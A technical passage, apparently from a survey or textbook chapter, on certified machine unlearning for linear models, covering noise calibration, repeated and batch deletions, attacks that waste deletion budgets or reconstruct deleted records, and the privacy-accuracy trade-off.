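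The formula σ = cε′/ε relies on the classical analysis of the Gaussian mechanism, which covers ε up to 1. Balle and Wang's exact condition for a fixed shift works at any ε, and at ε = 1 it would reduce σ from 4.4ε′ to about 3.2ε′. Neither formula accounts for the dependence between the residual and the noise, so an owner who uses the smaller σ also has to allow for the determinant and the larger tail of bᵀu.

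## Repeated deletions and observers who see several models

The owner draws the noise vector b once, before training, so it has to hide the errors left by every deletion until the next retraining. Guo and colleagues keep a running total of those errors and retrain when it gets too large. One noise vector can then hide many deletions from someone who sees only the latest model, but it hides almost nothing from someone who also kept an earlier model.

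### How the residuals add up

Suppose T deletions have left the owner with weights w_T and a gradient residual u_T. By the masking argument, w_T exactly minimizes the retained-data loss with the noise vector b − u_T. Deleting another point from that loss with a Newton step leaves a new residual of length at most ε′, the worst-case bound for a single deletion. With respect to the original noise vector b, the total residual is u_T plus this new residual. The total residual after T deletions therefore has length at most Tε′.

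The owner adds up the bounds and compares the total with the removal budget σε/c. If the next deletion would take the total over the budget, the owner discards the update, retrains on the retained data with a fresh b, and resets the total to zero. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is 2.3. In the running example with ten thousand points, where ε′ is 1, the budget allows two deletions between retrainings. With a million points, ε′ is 0.01 and the budget allows about 230.

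The residuals accumulate because the step H⁻¹Δ corrects only for the deleted point and carries u_T into the next residual unchanged. As with the error from unfinished training, an owner who keeps b can avoid this by using the full retained-data gradient, u_T − Δ, in the Newton step. The new residual then depends only on the length of the latest step, and the bound would stay at about 0.0101 as long as n remains close to a million. However, b is sensitive. Since b equals −∇L(w*; D), anyone who has b, the original weights and the retained data can calculate the total gradient of the deleted points.

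### A bound computed from the data

The worst-case bound allows so few deletions that Guo and colleagues replace it with one that the owner computes for each request. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the retained points, and let v = H⁻¹Δ be the Newton step. In a generalised linear model the Hessian is

H = XᵀSX + λ(n − 1)I,

where S is a diagonal matrix that holds the second derivative of the loss at each point. The penalty's part is the same for every w, so it cancels when we compare the Hessian at w* with H̄, its average along the step:

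u = (H̄ − H)v = Xᵀ(S̄ − S)Xv.

The length of this vector is at most the product of three numbers: ‖X‖, the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector; the largest entry of S̄ − S; and ‖Xv‖. The step changes each wᵀx_i by at most ‖v‖, so no entry of S̄ − S exceeds γ‖v‖. Therefore

‖u‖ ≤ γ ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖.

The worst-case bound follows from this one if every retained point lies along the step and the penalty supplies all the curvature. Real data rarely meet both conditions. In the earlier example with one weight and 100 people, the worst-case bound is 101, the data-dependent bound is 0.025 and the true residual is 0.0041. With the smaller value of γ and the factor of ½ from the previous section, the data-dependent bound falls to 0.0048, close to the true residual.

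On the MNIST threes and eights, Guo and colleagues found that the data-dependent bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, so using it let the same budget cover several orders of magnitude more deletions. The running total grew roughly in proportion to the number of deletions. The length of the step largely determines how much of the budget a deletion uses, so the oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model tends to memorise the details of such outliers.

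The data-dependent bound was still much larger than the true residual. One reason is that the derivation allows every wᵀx_i to change by ‖v‖, the full length of the step, but each one changes only by |x_iᵀv|. These are the absolute values of the entries of Xv, which the owner has already computed, so the owner can replace ‖v‖ with the largest of them. For ten thousand points in random directions with 784 weights, this would make the bound about seven times smaller. Another reason is that adding up the lengths of the residuals from different deletions ignores any cancellation between them.

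The owner can calculate each new residual exactly. It equals the gradient of L after the deletion, at the new weights, minus the gradient of L before the deletion, at the old weights. The noise vector appears in both gradients of L_b and cancels, so the owner doesn't need it. But the exact value includes no margin for the dependence between the residual and the noise, so the owner has to allow for this dependence separately.

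### Deleting a batch

The owner can also delete m points in a single Newton step, with Δ as the sum of their contributions. This takes one matrix inversion instead of m. The worst-case bound for the batch is

4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)),

which grows with the square of m, whereas m separate deletions add up to about m times the bound for one. For ten points in the smaller running example, the bounds are 100 and 10.

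The factor of m² appears because the error of a Newton step is proportional to the square of its length, and removing m points can move the weights m times as far as removing one. Deleting the points separately takes m short steps, with the Hessian recomputed before each, while deleting them as a batch takes one long step using only the Hessian at the starting weights.

Growth like m² is too pessimistic for a random batch. At the trained weights, the contributions of all n points add up to −b, so the average contribution is only −b/n. The contributions of randomly chosen points therefore largely cancel, and the length of their sum grows roughly like √m. The error then grows like m, the same rate as for separate deletions. Growth like m² is realistic when the points are similar, as they may be when one person withdraws all their records. The data-dependent bound reflects this difference because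 it uses the actual step.

### Retraining at the right moment

An owner who uses the worst-case bound could announce the retraining schedule in advance, but under the data-dependent bound, when the owner retrains depends on which points people delete and, through the trained weights, on b.

The dependence on b can invalidate the certificate. Suppose that deleting x would exceed the budget for 10% of noise vectors, and ignore the small residual left by the update. Let E be the set of models that training on the retained data produces from those noise vectors. Retraining gives a model in E with probability 10%. The deletion procedure gives one with probability 1%, because the original noise vector must be one of that 10%, which triggers retraining, and the new vector drawn for retraining must be one as well. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, certified removal requires a probability of at least 3.7%.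 The certificate fails in the same way whenever the probability that the deletion triggers retraining is between about 0.01% and 37%.

In a long run of deletions, the chance of retraining passes through this range as the running total approaches the budget, because some noise vectors reach the limit slightly sooner than others. An owner can avoid the problem by fixing the number of deletions between retrainings without looking at b or the trained weights. This number has to be low enough that the total stays within the budget for almost every b.

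The dependence on the data lets an attacker waste the owner's computing time. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, studied an attacker who contributes training data and later asks for its deletion. The attacker alters ordinary examples so that deleting them uses up as much of the budget as possible. Marchant and colleagues limited the size of the changes so that someone inspecting the data would be unlikely to notice them. The attacker does not know b. The table gives the average number of deletions the owner could handle between retrainings for a classifier that distinguishes threes from eights.

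| λ | σ | Ordinary points | Planted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 132 | 8.15 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 188 | 48.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,640 | 512 |

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is 2.3, and an ordinary deletion in the last row used about 0.0014. The worst-case bound for a dataset of that size is close to 1.

More noise did not always help. At λ = 0.00001, the owner could handle 3.6 ordinary deletions with σ = 1 but none with σ = 10. A weak penalty lets the noise push the weights far, and the logistic loss is nearly flat where predictions are very confident. The Newton steps are then probably long enough to use up even the larger budget.

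On the other datasets that Marchant and colleagues tried, planted points reduced the number of deletions between retrainings by 67% to 79%. The model's accuracy before any deletion hardly changed. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set.

This attack takes up the owner's time but doesn't expose anyone's data, since retraining is always a valid answer to a request. Marchant and colleagues discuss filtering out highly influential points, which would also exclude some honest contributors, and using a stronger penalty or more noise, which tends to reduce accuracy. A simpler way to limit the attack is to collect requests and retrain at most once per legal deadline period, as the French guidance allows.

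### An observer with the models from before and after

Certified removal doesn't cover an observer who kept the earlier weights w*. This observer can subtract them from the updated weights:

w⁻ − w* = H⁻¹Δ.

The two models share the same b, so their difference contains no fresh noise. The noise affects only the point at which the owner evaluates H and Δ. An observer who can estimate H, for example from public data of the same kind, can multiply the difference by it to get Δ, the deleted point's gradient plus λw*. In logistic regression the gradient is a multiple of x, so the observer learns the direction of the deleted data vector. If one feature has a known constant value, as when the model has an intercept, the observer also learns the vector's length.

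In the one-weight example, deleting a person with the label −1 raises the weight by 0.0317, and multiplying by the curvature of 22.09 gives Δ = 0.700. Deleting a person with the label +1 would have given −0.300. The sign of Δ therefore reveals the label, whatever the value of b. With σ = 5, the noise in each model's weight is much larger than the shift, but subtracting one weight from the other removes it. Retraining with a fresh b would have left noise in the difference with a standard deviation of about 0.31, because the two draws would be independent. The Newton update therefore protects the deleted person from this observer much less than retraining would.

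Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested this kind of subtraction on linear models trained without a noise term. They trained a model, removed one point, retrained from scratch, and tried to reconstruct the point from the two sets of weights. The attacker had public samples from the same distribution but none of the training data. For ridge regression (least squares with a penalty) on census income records, the reconstructions were almost perfect. They were less exact for logistic regression, where the calculation relies on a quadratic approximation, but many still closely resembled the deleted records. The attack also produced recognisable copies of deleted images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

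Attackers learned far less from a single linear model. Bertran and colleagues used a leading attack to guess from one model whether a given census record had been in the training data, and it did little better than chance. Deletion can therefore expose a person whose data was well protected before. The researchers deleted records by exact retraining, so a more accurate deletion method would not have helped.

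Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, formally define such attacks. In deletion inference, the observer sees both models and two records, and must identify which record the owner deleted. In deletion reconstruction, the observer must recover the record without seeing any candidates. Gao and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which satisfy certified removal with ε = 0, can reveal almost every feature of a deleted point to someone who can only query the two models. They also show that differential privacy with strong enough parameters prevents all of these attacks.

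For the random linear term, this means retraining with a fresh b and enough noise for the differential privacy guarantee. The retrained model contains no information about the deleted point, so the pair of models is as private as the first model alone.

Later work extends the attacks to larger models. *WARP* (2025) reconstructs data from the change in weights after approximate unlearning. Approximate unlearning methods often continue training on the retained data, which mixes the retained points' gradients into the change. Filtering out directions typical of the retained data improved the reconstructions. A Newton update doesn't mix in these gradients, because it moves the weights only in response to the deleted point. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reconstructed images better from the original and unlearned models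 together than from the original model alone. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text from the weights of language models before and after unlearning.

The usual defence is to withdraw the old model, but this isn't always possible. As *TRACE* points out, companies often keep old versions for rollback, auditing or debugging, and an owner can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Certifying a whole sequence of releases

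The method of Guo and colleagues certifies each model separately, which *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls pointwise certification. Its pathwise certification requires the whole sequence of published models to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a sequence of retrained models, each with its own noise. A single b can't provide this, because the differences between successive updates contain no noise, while the differences between retrained models do.

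Shang and colleagues leave the loss unperturbed and add fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at each release. They consider both an owner who keeps the accurate, unpublished weights and starts the next deletion from them, and an owner who keeps only the noisy published weights. In the second case, the next deletion also has to correct the error added by the noise.

Unpublished weights are discarded because stored information can undermine deletion. Chourasia and Shah show that a method can satisfy the guarantee at every release and still reveal a deleted record eventually if it stores partial computations that the record influenced and uses them in later models. Guo and colleagues' method has no unpublished weights, but it does carry forward the running total, which depends on the deleted points and affects when the owner next retrains.

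The table shows how many Newton steps per deletion Shang and colleagues prove are sufficient, and how the standard deviation of the noise on each weight scales, ignoring logarithmic factors. T is the number of deletions.

| What the owner certifies | Weights kept between deletions | Newton steps | Noise per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release | Unpublished | 1 | 1/√n |
| The whole sequence | Unpublished | 2 | √T/n |
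| Each release | Published only | 2 | 1/n |
| The whole sequence | Published only | 3 | √T/n |

Certifying a sequence of T releases requires √T times as much noise for the same error, because an observer can combine the evidence from all of them. A further Newton step reduces the error, so the noise can stay small. An owner who keeps only the published weights starts each deletion farther from the minimum, and so needs one more step. Shang and colleagues show that, with their noise levels and error tolerances, fewer steps are not always enough.

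These results hold for deletions of up to a fixed fraction of the dataset, and the errors don't build up as they do in Guo and colleagues' method. Each Newton step uses the full gradient of the retained-data loss, so it corrects earlier errors along with the new one. The owner of a model with a linear term could get this improvement only by keeping b.

The theory covers models whose number of weights grows in proportion to n and whose penalty has a fixed total strength. A worst-case bound on the residual would grow with n. Shang and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming Gaussian inputs, which are nearly perpendicular to any given step, so deleting a point changes each remaining prediction only slightly. The guarantees therefore hold for most random datasets of this kind but not for every dataset.

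In an experiment with 1,200 points, 300 weights and 300 deletions, the three-step version used about 125 times less computation than gradient descent. Over ten repetitions, 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed extra optimisation after the third step.

Even under pathwise certification, someone who compares successive models can still detect a deletion, because the certification guarantees only that the updates reveal little more than retraining with the same noise would. In another of the experiments, also with 300 weights, the weights published just before the last deletion were on average 2.8 from the retrained minimum. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 per weight, accounts for about 2.6 of this. The remainder suggests that the deletion itself moved the minimum by roughly 0.9. Along the direction of that move, the noise in the difference between two releases has a standard deviation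 of only about 0.21, so an observer who knew the retained data could usually detect the deletion.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, question whether the owner should have to hide all past deletions together. For each request, they compare the actual model with one from a run that never contained the requester's data but processed all earlier deletions the same way. Earlier deletions appear in both runs, so the noise for a new request doesn't have to grow with their number. Under this comparison, an owner who trains with differential privacy and then ignores deletion requests can satisfy any number of them at the same noise level, as long as each covers a limited number of points.

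The comparison makes sense only if people make their requests independently. If one person's departure leads others to leave, those others would not have made their requests in a world without that person's data, so the owner has to certify the whole group together. The separate certificates also don't combine into a guarantee that the final model resembles a retrained one. Benarroch and colleagues assume that the owner withdraws each model when the next one appears, because an observer could otherwise compare the models.

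### Requests that depend on published models

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts two people whose data a company has used. One can request deletion in response to the effects of other people's deletions. The other has to decide before the company publishes the final model, and has no recourse when it reproduces his personal information. Requests that respond to published models are therefore useful to the people making them, but they undermine the proof for the random linear term.

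The published weights depend on b, so a request that depends on the weights also carries information about b. In the one-weight example with σ = 5, suppose a person with the label −1 asks for deletion only if the published weight is above 1.044. This happens when b is below −5, which has a 16% probability. Whenever the owner receives the request, the updated weight is above 1.08. Retraining with a fresh b would give a weight that high only 16% of the time. At ε = 1, certified removal allows at most a 43% chance that the updated weight is above 1.08, but the actual chance is 100%.

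In Guo and colleagues' method, the owner draws b before training, and the example shows that this makes the method vulnerable to such requests. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* nevertheless lists it among the methods that withstand them, on the grounds that it adds its noise after solving the optimisation problem. Methods that draw their noise after each request don't have this weakness.

The same paper constructs a worse failure for SISA, a method that splits the data at random into several parts, trains a model on each, and combines their votes. To delete a point, the owner retrains only the models that were trained on it. In the paper's example, the data contains two copies of every point and is split into three parts, and each model classifies correctly only the points it was trained on. The majority vote is therefore right only for points whose two copies fall in different parts, which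 is about two-thirds of them. If people delete exactly those points, the combined model gets every remaining point wrong. Retraining all the models on a new random split would get about two-thirds of the remaining points right.

The paper's general remedy is to publish only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's own random choices. Such outputs reveal little about those choices, so requests based on the outputs can depend on the choices only slightly. A guarantee for requests fixed in advance therefore also holds, in slightly weaker form, for requests that respond to the outputs. This doesn't help an owner who publishes the weights of a model with a random linear term, because the weights and the training data together determine b exactly. It could help an owner who publishes only noisy predictions, but according to the paper, its constants are too large to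 be useful in most realistic settings. Shang and colleagues leave requests that respond to published outputs as an open problem for their method.

Deletion requests can also harm people who never made one. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a handful of points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by having those points deleted, even if the owner retrains perfectly after each deletion. The same tasks are secure when nobody can delete anything. The paper proposes a definition that limits what deletions can reveal about the remaining data while permitting exact sums and statistical learning.

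## How the noise scale trades privacy against accuracy

A larger noise scale σ gives a stronger guarantee, or lets the owner delete more points before retraining. But the linear term moves the trained weights away from the minimum of the ordinary loss, which reduces accuracy.

### The extra training loss

Let w* minimise the ordinary regularised loss L, and let w minimise the loss L_b with the linear term. At w the gradient of L is −b. Since L has a curvature of at least λn everywhere, every vector v satisfies

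L(v) ≥ L(w) − bᵀ(v − w) + (λn/2)‖v − w‖².

The right-hand side is smallest at v = w + b/(λn), where it equals L(w) − ‖b‖²/(2λn). Even the minimum of L can't be lower than this, so

L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ‖b‖²/(2λn).

For Gaussian noise the average of ‖b‖² is σ²d, so the average extra loss is at most σ²d/(2λn), or σ²d/(2λn²) per training point. An owner who deletes with Newton updates sets σ = cε′/ε, which turns the bound on the total extra loss into

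c²ε′²d/(2λnε²).

The cost grows as the square of the residual that the noise has to hide, and as 1/ε². Halving ε quadruples it.

In the running example, this bound is close to the true value. For small noise, the average extra loss is about ½σ² times the sum of 1/h, where h is the curvature in each of 784 perpendicular directions. The penalty gives each direction a curvature of 100, and the data add at most 2,500 across all directions, so the sum is at most 3% smaller than with the penalty alone.

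The table gives the bound per training point for one deletion at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, using the noise scales from earlier sections.

| How the owner handles the deletion | σ, n = 10,001 | Extra loss per point | σ, n = 1,000,001 | Extra loss per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton update, published calibration | 4.4 | 0.0075 | 0.044 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Newton update, total penalty kept fixed | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
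| Differential privacy, 2012 formula | 9.1 | 0.033 | 9.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Differential privacy, tightest formula | 3.4 | 0.0044 | 3.4 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

A model whose weights are all zero has a loss of 0.69 per point. With ten thousand points, any of these methods can handle one deletion at ε = 1 with an acceptable increase in loss. At ε = 0.1, the first row rises to 0.75, so the bound no longer rules out a model worse than one with zero weights. With a million points, all four increases are negligible. A hundred times more data reduces the added loss from differential privacy by a factor of 10⁴, because σ stays the same, and the added loss from the update by 10⁸, because the residual shrinks too.

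The number of deletions matters more. Under the worst-case bound, 100 deletions need 100 times the noise, which multiplies the added loss by 10,000. With ten thousand points, the added loss in the second row would rise to 4.7 per point, making the model useless. The data-dependent bound requires far less noise. In the experiments of Marchant and colleagues, an ordinary deletion at λ = 0.01 and σ = 10 used about 0.0014 of the budget. At that rate, σ = 0.6 would cover 100 deletions with an added loss of about 0.00015 per point, though the proof of this bound still has the gap described earlier.

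### Most of the extra loss is penalty

The extra loss overstates the harm to predictions, because much of it is the penalty on the random part of the weights, and this penalty doesn't directly affect how well the model classifies.

A prediction depends on the weights only through wᵀx. The noise changes wᵀx by about −xᵀH⁻¹b, which has a standard deviation of at most σ/(λn) when ‖x‖ ≤ 1. In the first row of the table, with ten thousand points, this bound is 0.044, so the noise is likely to flip only predictions that were already very close to the boundary between the two classes. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most ¼, so the noise adds at most about ⅛ × 0.044² = 0.00024 to the average loss on a point, around 3% of the extra loss in the table.

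The number of weights, d, doesn't appear in this calculation. The noise vector gets longer as d grows, but each prediction depends on the noise in only one direction. An owner who wants to know how much σ degrades the model should therefore check accuracy on test data as well as the training loss.

### When an update saves noise

If the total penalty stays fixed, the update requires σ = 1.1/(λ²n), while differential privacy alone requires σ = 3.4. The update therefore needs less noise when λ²n exceeds about 0.33, which means more than about 3,300 points at λ = 0.01 or 330,000 at λ = 0.001.

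The published calibration, in which the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, has a residual bound four times as large and needs about 13,000 points to break even at λ = 0.01. With 10,000 points, the first row of the table therefore shows a larger accuracy loss than the last. Compared with the 2012 formula alone, the published method looks better from about 4,800 points.

These thresholds hardly depend on the number of deletions the owner wants to support, but under the worst-case bounds, both noise scales grow in proportion to that number.

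### Choosing the penalty

The owner can also adjust the penalty strength λ. A stronger penalty makes the loss more curved, so a deletion moves the weights less, the Newton step leaves a smaller residual, and a given b has less effect. But it pulls the weights towards zero, away from the values that fit the data best.

To compare the two effects, let F(w) be the average error on the training points without the penalty. The bound on the extra loss implies that, for any weight vector v,

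F(w) ≤ F(v) + (λ/2)‖v‖² + ‖b‖²/(2λn²).

The second term on the right is the bias from the penalty, and the third is the loss added by the noise. If a good classifier needs weights of length 10, the bias term at λ = 0.01 can be as large as 0.5, far more than any added loss in the table, so the model's owner would want a weaker penalty.

Weakening the penalty reduces accuracy much more with an update than with differential privacy alone. For differential privacy, σ barely depends on λ as long as the total penalty is well above ¼, so halving λ doubles the accuracy lost to the noise. For the update, the worst-case σ is proportional to 1/λ², so the accuracy lost is proportional to 1/λ⁵, and halving λ multiplies it by 32.

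The table shows the result for an owner who has a million points and picks the λ that minimises the sum of the two terms when v has length 10. The total penalty stays fixed after deletions.

| Deletions to support | Method | Best λ | Bias plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differential privacy alone | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | Newton updates | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | Differential privacy alone | 0.009 | 0.94 |
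| 1,000 | Newton updates | 0.002 | 0.11 |

If λ can be chosen freely, differential privacy alone is better than updates for a single deletion, even with a million points. Its total grows in proportion to the number of deletions, while the total for updates grows only as the cube root, so updates become better after about 40 deletions. This threshold is only a rough guide because both totals are sums of upper bounds. Using the smaller data-dependent residuals would lower it.

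Researchers disagree about whether privacy should affect the choice of λ. Chaudhuri and colleagues allow that privacy may change the best value, and they compare the private and non-private models on that basis. Heinzler and colleagues treat λ as a modelling decision that the owner makes by testing accuracy, and argue that an unlearning method has to work at whatever value the owner chooses. That value is often small, and worst-case noise is largest when λ is small.

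The experiments used logistic regression on MNIST images compressed to between 15 and 50 numbers by a random projection. Points were deleted with a Newton step, and noise was then added to the updated weights. When the noise was calibrated to the curvature that the penalty guarantees, small values of the penalty strength λ gave nearly random predictions. When it was calibrated to the curvature of the retained data instead, accuracy approached that of exact retraining.

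If the retained data raise the minimum curvature per point from λ to λ_R, the noise that the Newton step needs falls by a factor of (λ_R/λ)³. Compressing the images from 784 dimensions to 15 allows a larger rise. The data can add a total curvature of at most n/4, so over 15 directions they could add up to 0.017 per point to the flattest one. Over 784 directions the limit is 0.0003, which at λ = 0.01 is a rise of 3% and would reduce the noise by less than a tenth. In uncompressed MNIST images the flattest directions gain nothing, because some pixels near the edges are always black.

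This method can't be used directly with the linear term, because it sets the noise after the request arrives and b has to exist before training. The data-dependent residual bound gives a similar benefit. It uses the actual Hessian, so well-spread data allow more deletions at the same σ.

### Accuracy and speed in practice

Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNIST, LSUN, SST and SVHN. For SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, they also had to train a neural network privately. On the MNIST threes and eights, they trained logistic regression directly on the pixels and varied λ, σ and ε. Raising λ or σ lowered test accuracy but allowed many more deletions before retraining. With the number of supported deletions fixed at 100, accuracy improved as ε rose, because a larger ε allows a smaller σ. Very large λ hurt accuracy because the penalty outweighed the data.

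The LSUN and SST tasks use features from large networks trained on public data, so only the linear classifier on top needs unlearning. LSUN contains photographs of ten kinds of scene, and Guo and colleagues used 100,000 of each. They trained ten classifiers, each separating one class from a balanced sample of the rest. The model classified 88.6% of test images correctly without support for deletion, and 83.3% with enough noise and regularisation to support over 10,000 deletions on average at ε = 1.

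The error rate rises by almost half, from 11.4% to 16.7%, though Guo and colleagues call the drop in accuracy small. The 10,000 deletions amount to 1% of the data. The result depends on the data-dependent bound, because the worst-case bound would not have allowed that many deletions at a useful accuracy.

SST consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative. The ordinary model reached 89.0% accuracy, in line with competitive earlier work. Again, a small loss of accuracy allowed a large number of deletions.

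| Dataset | Training | One deletion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, threes and eights | 15.6 s | 0.04 s | 390 |
| LSUN | 124 s | 0.48 s | 260 |
| SST | 61.5 s | 0.07 s | 880 |

These ratios compare one update with one retraining, which overstates the saving for an owner who can delay deletions. Ten thousand updates on LSUN would take 80 minutes, compared with two weeks for ten thousand separate retrainings. But an owner who collects a month of requests can answer them all with one retraining in about two minutes and keep the full 88.6% accuracy. On these datasets, the main benefit of accepting lower accuracy is deletion within a second of the request. Updates are easier to justify when training takes hours and the linear part is only the last step.

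### An independent comparison

*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) compared Guo's method with two others on six datasets, with 28 to 3,072 features and up to 9.9 million training points. All the models were logistic regressions with λ = 0.0001. One of the other methods takes a Newton step and then adds noise to the weights, with less noise in directions where the loss curves steeply. The other approximates the steps gradient descent would have taken without the deleted points, then adds equal noise to every weight.

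With the linear term, test accuracy stayed close to that of a noiseless model until σ reached about 10. On the full MNIST task with ten digits, σ = 100 reduced accuracy to about 68% of the noiseless value. The same σ in the other two methods left about 43% and 12% of it, and the last figure is roughly what random guessing would give. (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report the difference between two accuracies divided by their sum, which was 19%, 40% and 79%.)

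Comparing the two methods at the same σ doesn't show that the linear term gives better accuracy for the same protection, because the same σ moves the weights by different amounts. The total penalty on MNIST was 0.0001 × 60,000 = 6, so a linear term with σ = 100 moves each weight by at most about 17 in a typical draw, while noise with σ = 100 added directly to the weights moves each by about 100. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis didn't calculate ε. They judged a deletion by whether the updated and retrained models were equally accurate on the deleted points, which is a much weaker test than certified removal.

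Their timings are more informative. They used one Newton step to delete large groups of points, which in the hardest cases all came from a single class. With σ = 1, Guo's method was up to 168 and 29 times faster than retraining on the two datasets of digits, which have 784 features. On the two datasets with 2,000 or more features, it was at most 20 and 2.5 times faster. The time needed to invert the Hessian grows as d³, so the advantage shrinks as the number of features d increases. In a test without noise, splitting the deletion into eight smaller steps to improve accuracy removed almost all of the speed advantage on one of the datasets with 2,000 or more features and made the update slower than retraining on the other.

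In experiments, retrained models kept their test accuracy after half of the training points were deleted at random, and lost accuracy only after more than 90% were deleted. For a model owner with ordinary deletion requests, the noise is likely to reduce accuracy more than the missing data does.

### When there are about as many weights as points

The bound σ²d/(2λn) is uninformative when the penalty is weak, and it doesn't measure how far the weights end up from the true weights. Dwork and colleagues calculate the exact error in the limit where n and d grow with a fixed ratio r = d/n. They assume the labels come from a linear or logistic model with some true weight vector. In the simplest case, the entries of each x are independent random numbers with variance 1/d, which gives x a length of about 1. The total strength of the penalty and σ stay constant as n grows. Only the accuracy results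 need these assumptions, and the privacy guarantee holds for any data of bounded length.

The formulas are simplest for squared error with the penalty shrinking to zero. If there are more points than weights, the average squared error per weight approaches

r/(1 − r) · e² + r²/(1 − r)³ · σ²,

where e² is the variance of the random errors in the labels. The first term is the error of ordinary regression, and the second is the price of the linear term. With 13 points per weight, as in the smaller running example, the price is about 0.008σ². With two points per weight it is 2σ², and with ten points for every nine weights it is 810σ². With fewer points than weights it is infinite, as mentioned earlier.

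The cube in the denominator comes from the flattest directions. Noise of size b moves the weights by b/h along a direction with curvature h, so the squared error depends on the average of 1/h². As the number of weights approaches the number of points, the smallest curvatures approach zero and dominate this average.

The error on the training data behaves differently. The average squared residual approaches

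(1 − r)e² + r²/(1 − r) · σ² for r below 1, and r/(r − 1) · σ² for r above 1.

A model with more weights than training points fits its training data perfectly without noise. With noise, the training error peaks sharply when the number of weights equals the number of points. Dwork and colleagues were the first to observe this peak. The second term for r below 1 is twice the exact extra training loss per point, in a case where the strong convexity bound is infinite.

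A positive penalty keeps all of these errors finite. Dwork and colleagues then obtain the error by solving two equations in two unknowns for a version of linear regression that limits the influence of outliers, and three equations in three unknowns for logistic regression. For logistic regression, the trained weights behave like

α · (true weights) − γb + independent Gaussian noise,

where α measures the bias and γ measures how strongly the linear term shows up in the weights. The three equations determine α, γ and the size of the remaining noise, so an owner whose data roughly fit the assumptions could predict the cost of a given σ before training. Dwork and colleagues also extend the differential privacy guarantee to arbitrarily weak penalties, whereas the tightest earlier formula needs a total strength above ¼ for logistic regression.

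In this setting, the choice of noise distribution can decide whether a deletion method works. Zou and colleagues show that a single Newton step leaves the weights about 1/√n from the retrained ones. Noise with density proportional to exp(−a‖b‖) must then have length about d/√n, and it changes the prediction on a new data point in a random direction by about 1/√d of that length. When d is proportional to n, this change doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Gaussian noise only needs length about √d/√n, so its effect on a prediction falls as 1/√n.

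Simulations in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* agree with this. They used equal numbers of data points and weights, from 500 to 5,000 of each. The first kind of noise changed the test loss by about the same amount at every size, while the change from Gaussian noise fell roughly as 1/√d. Both methods used a privacy parameter of 0.75, but for the Gaussian method this meant a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, which corresponds to about ε = 2.7 at δ = 0.0001. The Gaussian method's weaker guarantee explains part of the gap at any one size, but not why the gap widens as the models grow.

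## Noise in the loss compared with noise added to the weights

An owner can also use output perturbation, which adds fresh noise to the weights after each deletion update instead of putting noise into the loss. Both designs can use the same Newton step and so have the same error to hide, but they differ in how the error is measured and how the noise is spread.

| | Random linear term | Output noise |
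|---|---|---|
| When the owner draws the noise | Once, before training | Afresh for each published model |
| What the noise has to hide | The gradient residual | The distance between the updated and the retrained weights |
| Noise on the weights along a direction with curvature h | σ/h | The same in every direction |
| Cost if nobody ever asks for a deletion | Some accuracy, from the start | None, if only the deletion procedure adds noise |
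| Independent of the update's error | No | Yes |

### From a gradient residual to a weight distance

When the weights move, the gradient of the retained-data loss changes by at least λ(n − 1) times the distance they move. We can therefore bound the distance between the updated and retrained weights by dividing a residual bound by about λn. In the running example with ten thousand points, the output noise needs a standard deviation of 0.043 per weight, as calculated earlier. With a million points, the distance bound is 0.000001 and the standard deviation is 0.0000043.

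Dividing by λn assumes that all the curvature comes from the penalty. In directions where that is true, the two designs add the same noise to the weights. Where the data add curvature, the linear term moves the weights less, because its effect is σ/h, where h is the actual curvature. Output noise stays the same, because it is set for the flattest possible direction. In the example with one weight and 100 people, the penalty guarantees a curvature of about 1 but the actual curvature is 22, so output noise would be 22 times as large as the noise from the linear term.

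With 784 weights, the size of this advantage depends on the penalty. At λ = 0.01 and ten thousand points, the penalty supplies most of the curvature in almost every direction, and output noise raises the training loss by at most about 6% more than the linear term does. At λ = 0.0001, the data can supply most of the curvature. If they supply the most they can, output noise raises the loss by 4 to 18 times as much as the linear term does, depending on how evenly the curvature is spread.

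Adding noise to the weights has the advantage of a simpler proof. The owner finishes the update before drawing the noise, so the Gaussian mechanism applies without the changes that the linear term requires. Balle and Wang's exact condition also applies.

The owner can train without noise only under the definition of certified unlearning that applies the deletion procedure on both sides of the comparison. Otherwise, the owner has to add noise after every training run.

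### A Newton step followed by noise

Sekhari and colleagues train without noise and store one extra object, the Hessian at the trained weights. With 784 weights this matrix has about 0.6 million entries, compared with 7.8 million numbers for ten thousand data points, and its size doesn't depend on n. To delete m points, the owner

1. subtracts the deleted points' second derivatives from the stored Hessian,
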